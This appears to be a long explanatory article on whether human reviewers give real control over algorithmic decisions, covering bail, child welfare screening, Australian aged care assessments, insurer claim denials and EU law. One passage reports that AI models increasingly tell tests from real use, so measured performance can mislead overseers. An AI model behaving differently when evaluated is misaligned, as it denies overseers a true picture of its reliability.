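About 10% of the judges, however, beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, for similar defendants, and used the facts in its score in much the same way. The researchers therefore think the difference came from how these judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while their less accurate colleagues gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or counselling, and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

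The less accurate judges often gave too much weight to information of little use, such as an address in another state. They also became stricter after seeing a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, so the next person could go to jail because of an unrelated case. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows these judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods of such a case. The more accurate judges showed no such drop.

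The researchers could estimate how many good judges there were, but they could not reliably identify which ones, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise even with an average of about 600 cases each. A court therefore could not rely on these estimates to let only the best judges override the algorithm.

Judges also had few chances to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the video hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The results describe quick reviews of a file, and judges who question defendants at length might do better or worse. The comparison also covers only missed court dates and new arrests, because the law there allowed judges to consider nothing else. It can't measure whether judges were merciful or whether defendants felt listened to.

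*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which judges received a pre-trial risk assessment's recommendations in some cases but not others. The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judges with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

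These studies used different algorithms and measured accuracy differently, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that a court can't assume its algorithm is better than its judges just because another city's was. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on such tools and concluded that they have so far had at most modest effects on pre-trial and sentencing decisions. An algorithm that would do well alone may therefore make little difference if judges are free to ignore it.

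### Screeners who resisted false scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in a tool that Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its child welfare hotline staff in August 2016. The tool scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, reflecting the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report. Call workers decide whether to investigate. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the screen displays "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

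For some time, the system calculated some inputs incorrectly because database queries returned zeros instead of facts about a family's past. As a result, some scores were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those that workers had seen, covering 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers paid attention to the tool, so if they resisted false scores, it wasn't because they ignored every score. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but they chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

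They were good at avoiding omission errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. When a case deserved the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever the displayed score, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations supported the workers' choices. When workers investigated a report with an understated score of 11 to 15, the social worker who visited the family offered services in more than half of the cases, compared with 15% for other reports displaying the same scores.

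Workers did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that displayed the mandatory label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. So they were more sceptical of the mistaken labels, even though ignoring one required a supervisor's approval. But they still investigated most of these families, some of whom may have needed a visit anyway, since a score below 18 didn't mean a child was safe. At lower scores, workers showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

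Selective adherence did not appear to be a problem here. Investigations of cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose for both Black and White children, slightly more for White children, and the increase did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

The study defined an "error" as a difference between the displayed score and the one the tool should have produced. It therefore shows that workers corrected for faulty data, but not that they could predict children's futures better than a working tool. Many of the mistaken scores were also close to the correct ones. Because the researchers studied an accident rather than running an experiment, they could not vary the conditions to find out what made the workers so resistant.

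De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the correct records elsewhere in the county's system, so they did not depend on the inputs the fault had corrupted. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. Workers who joined later and always had a score in front of them might not develop the same skill.

The tool displayed only a score, without its inputs or an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner. But workers might also have assumed that they had seen everything relevant and been less inclined to open the original records.

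### Private information and feedback

The successful screeners and the better judges both used relevant information that the score had missed. The screeners' score missed it because the data were faulty, and the judges' because the algorithm had never included it. The payroll letter could give a loan officer information of this kind. If he has only the software's score and the three features behind it, he can check the addition, but he cannot know that the late payment is not evidence about the applicant. Even if he is conscientious, his value of d for such errors is then close to zero.

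Judges with extra information also needed to learn which facts mattered, since the less accurate judges had that information too and used it badly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give people no chance to learn this. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

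In the studies with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In those without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. The difference was clearer when the AI explained its answers. In those cases, g was 0.30 with feedback, though this too was uncertain, and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that explanations help only people who can find out whether to believe them. If so, explanations may have made no difference on average because they helped in some cases and misled in others.

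None of these experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly. They also warn that people learn little from feedback that is late or unreliable.

Feedback on decisions about people is often slow and incomplete. A loan officer may wait two years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and he learns about only some of his mistakes. If he overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the loss will eventually appear in the bank's files, but if he upholds a wrongful refusal, he will never find out that the applicant would have repaid. He could therefore learn from experience to override less, even if most of his mistakes are refusals he should have overridden. Bail judges have the same problem with the defendants they jail.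 An institution can give reviewers better feedback by testing them on old cases with known results, but a lender's old cases won't show whether refused applicants would have repaid unless it sometimes lends to people it would normally refuse.

Most of this research also predates today's language models. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected end in mid-2023, and the hotline tool was a statistical model that produced a number. A reviewer may now receive a fluent written assessment of an applicant's whole file. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with help from more than 100 experts, includes threats to human autonomy among the broad risks of general-purpose AI. It also describes two features of these systems that make review harder.

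Models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so an institution that measures e in a test and puts it into the review formula may get the wrong answer about whether it needs reviewers. Their abilities are also "jagged", meaning that they can answer expert-level science questions and still fail at apparently simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. People usually expect someone who handles the hard parts well to get the easy parts right. A loan officer who expects the same of software may examine its reasoning about the payroll letter and never check whether it counted the late payments correctly.

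## What gives people real control over an automated system

A loan officer may believe an applicant's payroll letter and still be unable to help. The bank may forbid him to grant a loan the software has refused, give him only forty seconds per file, or cut his bonus when he goes against the software's score.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as meaningful only if someone's active involvement improves the system's decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), summarises a more detailed account by the philosopher Sarah Sterz and her co-authors. In that account, an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over his own conduct (he can't be exhausted or drunk),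 and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer affects all four through its rules, files, workload, training and treatment of staff who disagree with the software.

### Authority: Australia's aged care assessments

Australia's health department introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool in July 2024 and made it mandatory in November 2025, according to a submission to Parliament by the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. An assessor interviews an older person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then sets the level of funding for care at home, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The assessor can plan services within that funding but can't change either result.

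The assessor controls the system's inputs but not its decision. If she thinks the result is wrong, she can influence it only by recording false answers.

The origin of the ban is unclear. Senator Paul Scarr traced it to page 37 of a user guide for assessors, but said in *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026) that the rule cited there didn't mention overriding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later found that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. Both can be right, because assessors can lack the power to override even if no rule forbids it.

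By 23 January 2026 the department had received 414 requests for internal review and resolved two, according to a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a Senate inquiry later heard the total had risen to 834. Some people whose health had deteriorated asked for a reassessment and were classified for less support than before. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so only a small share of people may have complained. But the error rate can't be calculated from the number of requests, because many frail people with a wrong result will never have asked for a review.

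The government had reasons for wanting uniform results. HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) quotes the aged care minister, Sam Rae, saying that the tool "is doing a good job", and reports his claim that waits for an assessment had fallen from up to ten months to less than one month. The department also argued that standard rules distribute limited funds more consistently. Overrides would bring back some of the differences between assessors.

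On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Because this override corrects only underestimates, it would raise spending even if assessors always used it correctly. Rae put the cost at A$6 billion to A$11 billion and said people would wait about five months longer for care. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these figures unsubstantiated.

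Rae offered a narrower alternative. An assessment delegate, the official who gives the final sign-off, could refer a case to the head of the department, who could then change the result. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Referral would probably produce fewer unnecessary overrides than the Senate's bill, because only a determined delegate would refer a case, but for the same reason it could leave many mistakes uncorrected. The assessor who met the applicant would also have no power to change the result and would have to persuade an official who had not met the applicant.

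The ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably and failed to comply with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, on transparency and independent auditing. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but Anderson replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He recommended that delegates be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, a recommendation the department only "noted".

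Anderson did not test how often the algorithm's results were clinically wrong, so nobody can calculate whether overrides would remove more mistakes than they added. His recommendation is still sensible for obvious errors. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, whom the system had assigned a wait of ten to eleven months. If an assessor can see that such a patient will deteriorate before help arrives, someone should be able to act on that without first measuring the algorithm's average accuracy.

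By July, the bill had not passed the lower house. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law to let assessors override the algorithm. The override had evidently not become law by then.

### Information and time

An override is of little use to an assessor who can't tell when to use it. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the public had no meaningful explanation of how the tool turned answers into a result. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results.

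Software may calculate a high level of uncertainty and still issue a decision, unless its designers have built in a way for it to stop. The EDPS rejects the assumption, which designers sometimes make, that systems will pass unusual cases to a human. The paper recommends, for example, that a benefits system alert an official when income records conflict with what a claimant declared.

Such alerts work only for problems that are visible in the data. Nothing in the car loan applicant's file would trigger an alert, because the payroll failure isn't recorded there. The bank will learn about the failure only if it gives her a way to mention it and gives somebody time to read what she sends.

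Reporters found an extreme shortage of time at Cigna, an American health insurer. Its software, PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that the company would pay for. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

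300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

At two minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 10,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 claims at a time, so the average of just over a second per claim doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each one for that long.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. It later described PxDx as simple sorting technology that did not use artificial intelligence. But a patient who has already had a test can still be billed for it, and a simple rule can be as automatic as a complex one. The doctor's signature could add something only if comparing codes wasn't enough to settle a claim, and in that case 1.2 seconds left no time to find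 out what else mattered.

Few institutions can review every decision thoroughly. Suppose a bank refuses 200 applicants a day, ten of them wrongly, and its loan officer has 420 minutes a day to review the refusals. If he skims every file for about two minutes, he may catch 5% of the mistakes, or one every two days. If he instead spends ten minutes on each of 42 files chosen at random, he will see about two of the mistakes, and if he catches 60% of those, he will correct more than one a day. If the 42 files come from applicants who asked for a review, and include five of the ten wrongly refused, he will correct three a day at the same rate. These figures leave out any correct refusals he might overturn. A bank that wants to correct mistakes should therefore review fewer files and spend longer on each, although relying on requests favours people who know they can ask.

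Participants in Faas and colleagues' 2025 workshops had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make.

### Competence and the price of disagreeing

Authority can do harm when the person who has it lacks the skill to use it. The Australian ombudsman found that the department had not checked that all assessors had the clinical qualifications it required. If the department restores the override without fixing this, some of the people correcting the algorithm may be unqualified.

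Automation can also erode the human skill it relies on. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the routine work and leave operators the tasks that couldn't be automated. Operators then face the hardest cases with less practice than before. A bank could counter this by having loan officers decide some applications without seeing a score, though this would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

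A competent reviewer may still keep quiet out of self-interest. He will look foolish, or worse, if he overrides the software and it turns out to have been right. Let p be the officer's own estimate of the probability that the software is wrong. Let b be the trouble he can expect for a bad override, and c the trouble for wrongly following the software. The rule for setting thresholds applies here too, so he protects himself best by overriding only when

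p > b / (b + c)

If a bank's reviewer would be penalized nine times as heavily for a bad override as for letting a wrongful refusal stand, he needs to be 90% sure that a refusal is wrong before he overrides it. Since the bank rarely discovers its wrongful refusals, his penalty for them may be close to zero, in which case his safest policy is never to override.

Some employers also explicitly penalize staff for departing from an algorithm's predictions. Ross and Herman (2023), in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, investigated naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group that managed older patients' stays in rehabilitation. Managers set case workers a target of keeping the length of stays within 1% of the software's prediction, and those who missed it could be disciplined or fired. The company said the software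 was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. But if case workers could lose their jobs for departing from a prediction, they had little more freedom than Australia's assessors, whatever the formal rules allowed.

Abolishing every consequence would also protect careless and prejudiced overrides. It would be better to make b and c more equal by asking the officer for a short reason whenever he departs from the score and checking a sample of the cases where he followed it.

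### Blame without control

When these conditions are missing, the reviewer's signature can still be useful to the institution. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the policy researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which a human rubber-stamps automated decisions. He assessed whether a person has any real influence by practical criteria such as their time, their qualifications, the information they can see and their authority to change the result. Cigna's denials would fail this test because reviewers spent too little time on them, even if they met the other criteria.

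The EDPS applies the term more loosely, to human decisions influenced by a system's recommendation. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The EDPS is more persuasive when it advises institutions whose reviewers rely heavily on recommendations to assume that the system is effectively deciding by itself, and to design their safeguards accordingly.

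Requiring a human to approve every decision doesn't ensure real control. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by Baum and Laux to argue that a person in the loop who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. A loan officer who must review 200 refusals a day (in the loop) may therefore have less control than a colleague who monitors the system (on the loop) and has time to investigate five.

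In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person overseeing it often takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Investigators and the press nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators. Even if the operators made mistakes, Elish's point is that they took more of the blame than their limited control justified.

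The loan officer could be in the same position if the bank's applicant complains. His name is on the refusal, although he didn't choose the features or the threshold and had no time to check the result. The bank can tell the applicant that a qualified employee made the decision, and tell a regulator that the employee should have been more careful.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make reviewers think before they see the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw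 a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

This remedy would cost an institution money, because the software saves a loan officer little work if he must first reach his own decision on every file. Deciding first also does not always prevent anchoring, which affected the pathologists even though they had made their own estimates first. But if the bank records his first decision, it can see how often the software changed his mind and whether the changes were improvements.

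Explanations sometimes make people worse at catching an automated system's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to classify product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

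In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI. On hard mazes, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when an explanation made its answer easy to check. By this standard, "minus 15 points for a late payment on 3 March" is more useful to the officer than "payment history reduced this score", because he can look up what happened on that date.

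Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert when mistakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into some luggage X-rays and telling screeners afterwards whether they spotted them.

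A lender could do the same with planted files. If an officer sees 50 planted wrong refusals over several months and catches 30, the lender can estimate that he catches 60% of such mistakes, give or take about 14 percentage points. It should also track how he handles refusals it knows are correct, or he could get a perfect score by overriding everything. Planted files would give him prompt feedback, which ordinary loan decisions don't. However, the evidence for this method comes from searching images, and the files would measure only how well he catches the kinds of mistakes the lender thought of.

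Better interfaces can make oversight less tedious, but they do less to give overseers influence. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors complained that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. The researchers then changed the interface in six ways. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the task more stimulating, and they liked sharing examples with one another. But they still didn't know whether their work mattered. Their feedback had been used to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. The researchers concluded that an interface can't make up for the missing connection between overseers' feedback and the system's behavior. The study had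 only eight tutors and didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it is better evidence of how people experience oversight than of how accurate they are.

### Justifying the system before using it

All these remedies assume that the institution will use the software and needs to supervise it. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, questioned that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required that human involvement be meaningful. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies do harm, because promising a human reviewer makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid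 responsibility for them.

He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency should need democratic approval before going ahead.

Green's view of reviewers is somewhat too pessimistic. The Allegheny County screeners resisted many false scores, and about a tenth of the bail judges beat their algorithm. But nobody could have known this without testing them, which supports his demand for evidence in advance. A stronger objection is that his proposal requires evidence only for the new system. An agency might spend two years justifying software while its officials continued to make worse decisions that they never had to justify. The agency could reduce this problem by testing its existing process in the same way.

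Under such a requirement, the ombudsman's objection in Australia would have come up before November 2025. The health department would have had to show that its trials covered the version it was about to use and explain how assessors could oversee results they had no power to change.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam came close to following Green's advice. After the childcare benefits scandal, the city set out to build fair software to identify welfare applications that officials should investigate for errors or fraud. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

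The designers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. They gave it 15 features and left out nationality, gender and age. A high score led a person to investigate, but could not by itself stop anyone's benefit. The city also hired outside experts and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project but had no power to stop it, and the city continued.

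Before using the model on real applicants, the city tested it for bias and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The designers gave some training cases more weight, and the gap largely disappeared in tests. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also marked more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding the ones that deserved it. The city abandoned Smart Check in November 2023.

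Smart Check's critics could say that the city should have listened to the welfare council and saved the money. Its defenders could say that the safeguards worked, because the city found the faults in a short pilot and stopped, whereas Robodebt continued for years after the public objected. But the careful design did not make the model work. Its formula could be inspected, it used few features, and a correction had succeeded in the laboratory, yet none of this showed how the model would treat new applicants.

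Caseworkers reviewing individual files could hardly have discovered the new bias. Each would have seen some mistaken flags, but could not have told from any single file that the system wrongly flagged women or Dutch citizens more often. The city found the pattern by comparing results across groups, and it could act on the finding because it had not yet committed to using the system.

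## What the law counts as a human decision

Amsterdam's Smart Check would only have flagged applications for a person to investigate. European data protection law treats this differently from letting software decide alone. An institution can therefore change its legal duties by adding a reviewer, and courts and regulators have had to decide how much the reviewer must do.

### The parts of Article 22

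The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

- It is a decision about that person, and not just a step in storing or sorting data.
- It is based "solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do.
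- It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, as when an agency ends a benefit. The woman who wants a car loan has no right to one, so a refusal leaves her legal position unchanged. The refusal still affects her significantly, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The National Law Review, an American legal publication, adds the examples of lost income, refusal of insurance and rejection of a job application.

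The regulation does not define "solely". In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, which would exempt a bank whose clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal. They wrote that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. On this view, a decision is solely automated when no human had a meaningful part in it, even if a human signed it. The guidelines do not bind courts, however.

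Article 22 also has exceptions. Software may decide alone in any of these situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

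The bank would probably rely on the contract exception, and much would then depend on whether the automated decision was "necessary". A lender that receives 40 applications a day would struggle to show that it needed software to decide them, because employees could do it. One that receives 40,000 and promises an answer within a minute has a better case, although it chose to make that promise. If the exception applies, the software may lawfully refuse the applicant, and Article 22 gives her only the chance to bring in a human afterwards.

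### When a score is already the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency instead of calculating their own. The agency can then claim that it makes no decisions, and the lender can claim that its own staff make them.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on them and to delete some entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions.

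The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, people would lose protection because the work was split between two companies and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even to people who never object.

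An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of Article 22's exceptions for its scoring, even when an employee of another company sends the refusal.

The judgment leaves open how strong the reliance must be. A high refusal rate doesn't by itself show that the reliance is strong enough, since a careful loan officer will usually agree with an accurate score. But if the bank also refuses nearly all the low-scoring applicants whose files contain good evidence in their favour, the score is determining the outcome.

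The law is also less clear when the same bank calculates the score and employs the loan officer. The Court was considering two separate companies, and its reasoning relied partly on that separation. Its concern about evasion applies equally within a single bank, but a bank could argue that its own officer can find out how the score was calculated and is free to depart from it.

### Drivers and the reviewers behind their suspensions

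Several drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only produced signals, which a specialist team investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before deactivating an account. In March 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

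The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the judges considered the human role in the decisions not much more than symbolic. Having a second employee sign did not help Uber, because the company could not show what the people signing had contributed. The court did not need proof that they had approved everything blindly.

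The Dutch data protection authority's later case against Uber began with a different complaint, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers they linked to fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated others with low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

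Uber disputes the finding. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could contest the decisions. The systems flagged suspected fraud when, for example, a driver seemed to take detours to raise the fare or accept trips without intending to complete them. Either behaviour can have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, that may not appear in the trip data.

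The length of a suspension matters because Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next". Even a brief suspension can be serious for someone who pays rent out of that week's fares, though it would be harder to argue that Article 22 covers a ten-minute suspension.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but it also covers other years and the suspensions for suspected fraud. The GDPR ties its maximum fines to a company's worldwide turnover, and the regulator calculated this one as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. If fines rose only with the number of victims, a company as large as Uber might pay less in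 fines than it would to hire reviewers.

The company announced in August that it would appeal, and the decision was not yet final later that month. Large GDPR fines often shrink or disappear on appeal. Even if this one is upheld, it will give little guidance on token reviewers. The regulator objected that nobody had been involved at all, so it did not have to decide how much a reviewer must do. The drivers' victory in 2023 is the more useful precedent on that question, although it involved no fine.

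### What the AI Act expects of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act, a law of 2024, regulates the systems themselves. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, evaluating workers and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

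- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button

Article 26 also requires the institution using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system is used to identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

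Article 14 is about what a human is able to do, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what a human did in a particular decision. Suppose the bank's loan officer has a clear screen, good training and an override button, but approves every refusal without reading it. The developer may have done all that Article 14 requires, while the bank is still taking solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Conversely, an officer might study each file carefully but use software that gives him no way to notice when it malfunctions.

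In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, detect, interpret and intervene. The experiments on human review partly support them, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still be unable to tell which results to distrust.

Schwemer and Koivisto also think that EU lawmakers trust human decision-makers too readily. People's faults are familiar, so lawmakers may keep a poor practice merely because humans carry it out, and overlook a well-designed system that would do better. They suggest that lawmakers agree on common definitions of oversight, intervention and review, which the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's rules for online platforms currently define differently.

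### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers then separated the AI Act proposals from the rest because the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and any extension had to come before then, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). They postponed the duties for uses such as lending and recruitment to 2 December 2027, so the loan applicant can't yet benefit from Article 14, even if she lives in the EU.

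The Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a prohibition into a statement of when automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would have remained, but a company could have relied on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That would have settled the argument about necessity in the bank's favour. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, opposed the proposal as a move away from the general ban.

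Supporters could answer that the present wording leaves lenders unsure whether their software is lawful, and that applicants would keep their right to human intervention. But applicants would have to use that right after being refused, and lenders would have less reason to involve a person before refusing them.

Member state governments appear to have resisted the change. Their negotiators' draft of 20 February 2026 removed it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The draft did not rule out a later compromise with the European Parliament. In late August 2026, the National Law Review was still advising businesses to treat automated decisions as lawful only under the limited exceptions.

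### Other ways to draw the line

Lawmakers elsewhere have recently chosen quite different tests:

| Law | May software decide alone? | What must a human do? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Only under an exception | Intervene if the person asks, where a contract or consent is the basis | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Not the question it settles | Be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | High-risk uses listed in the Act: from 2 December 2027 |
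| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Usually, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Intervene if the person asks | New rules apply since February 2026 |
| California, SB 947 | Not to discipline or dismiss a worker | Corroborate output on which the employer primarily relies | Signed 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 |
| Australia, disability insurance amendments | Yes, under listed provisions | Write the rule in advance and decide cases outside it | Assent 20 August 2026 |
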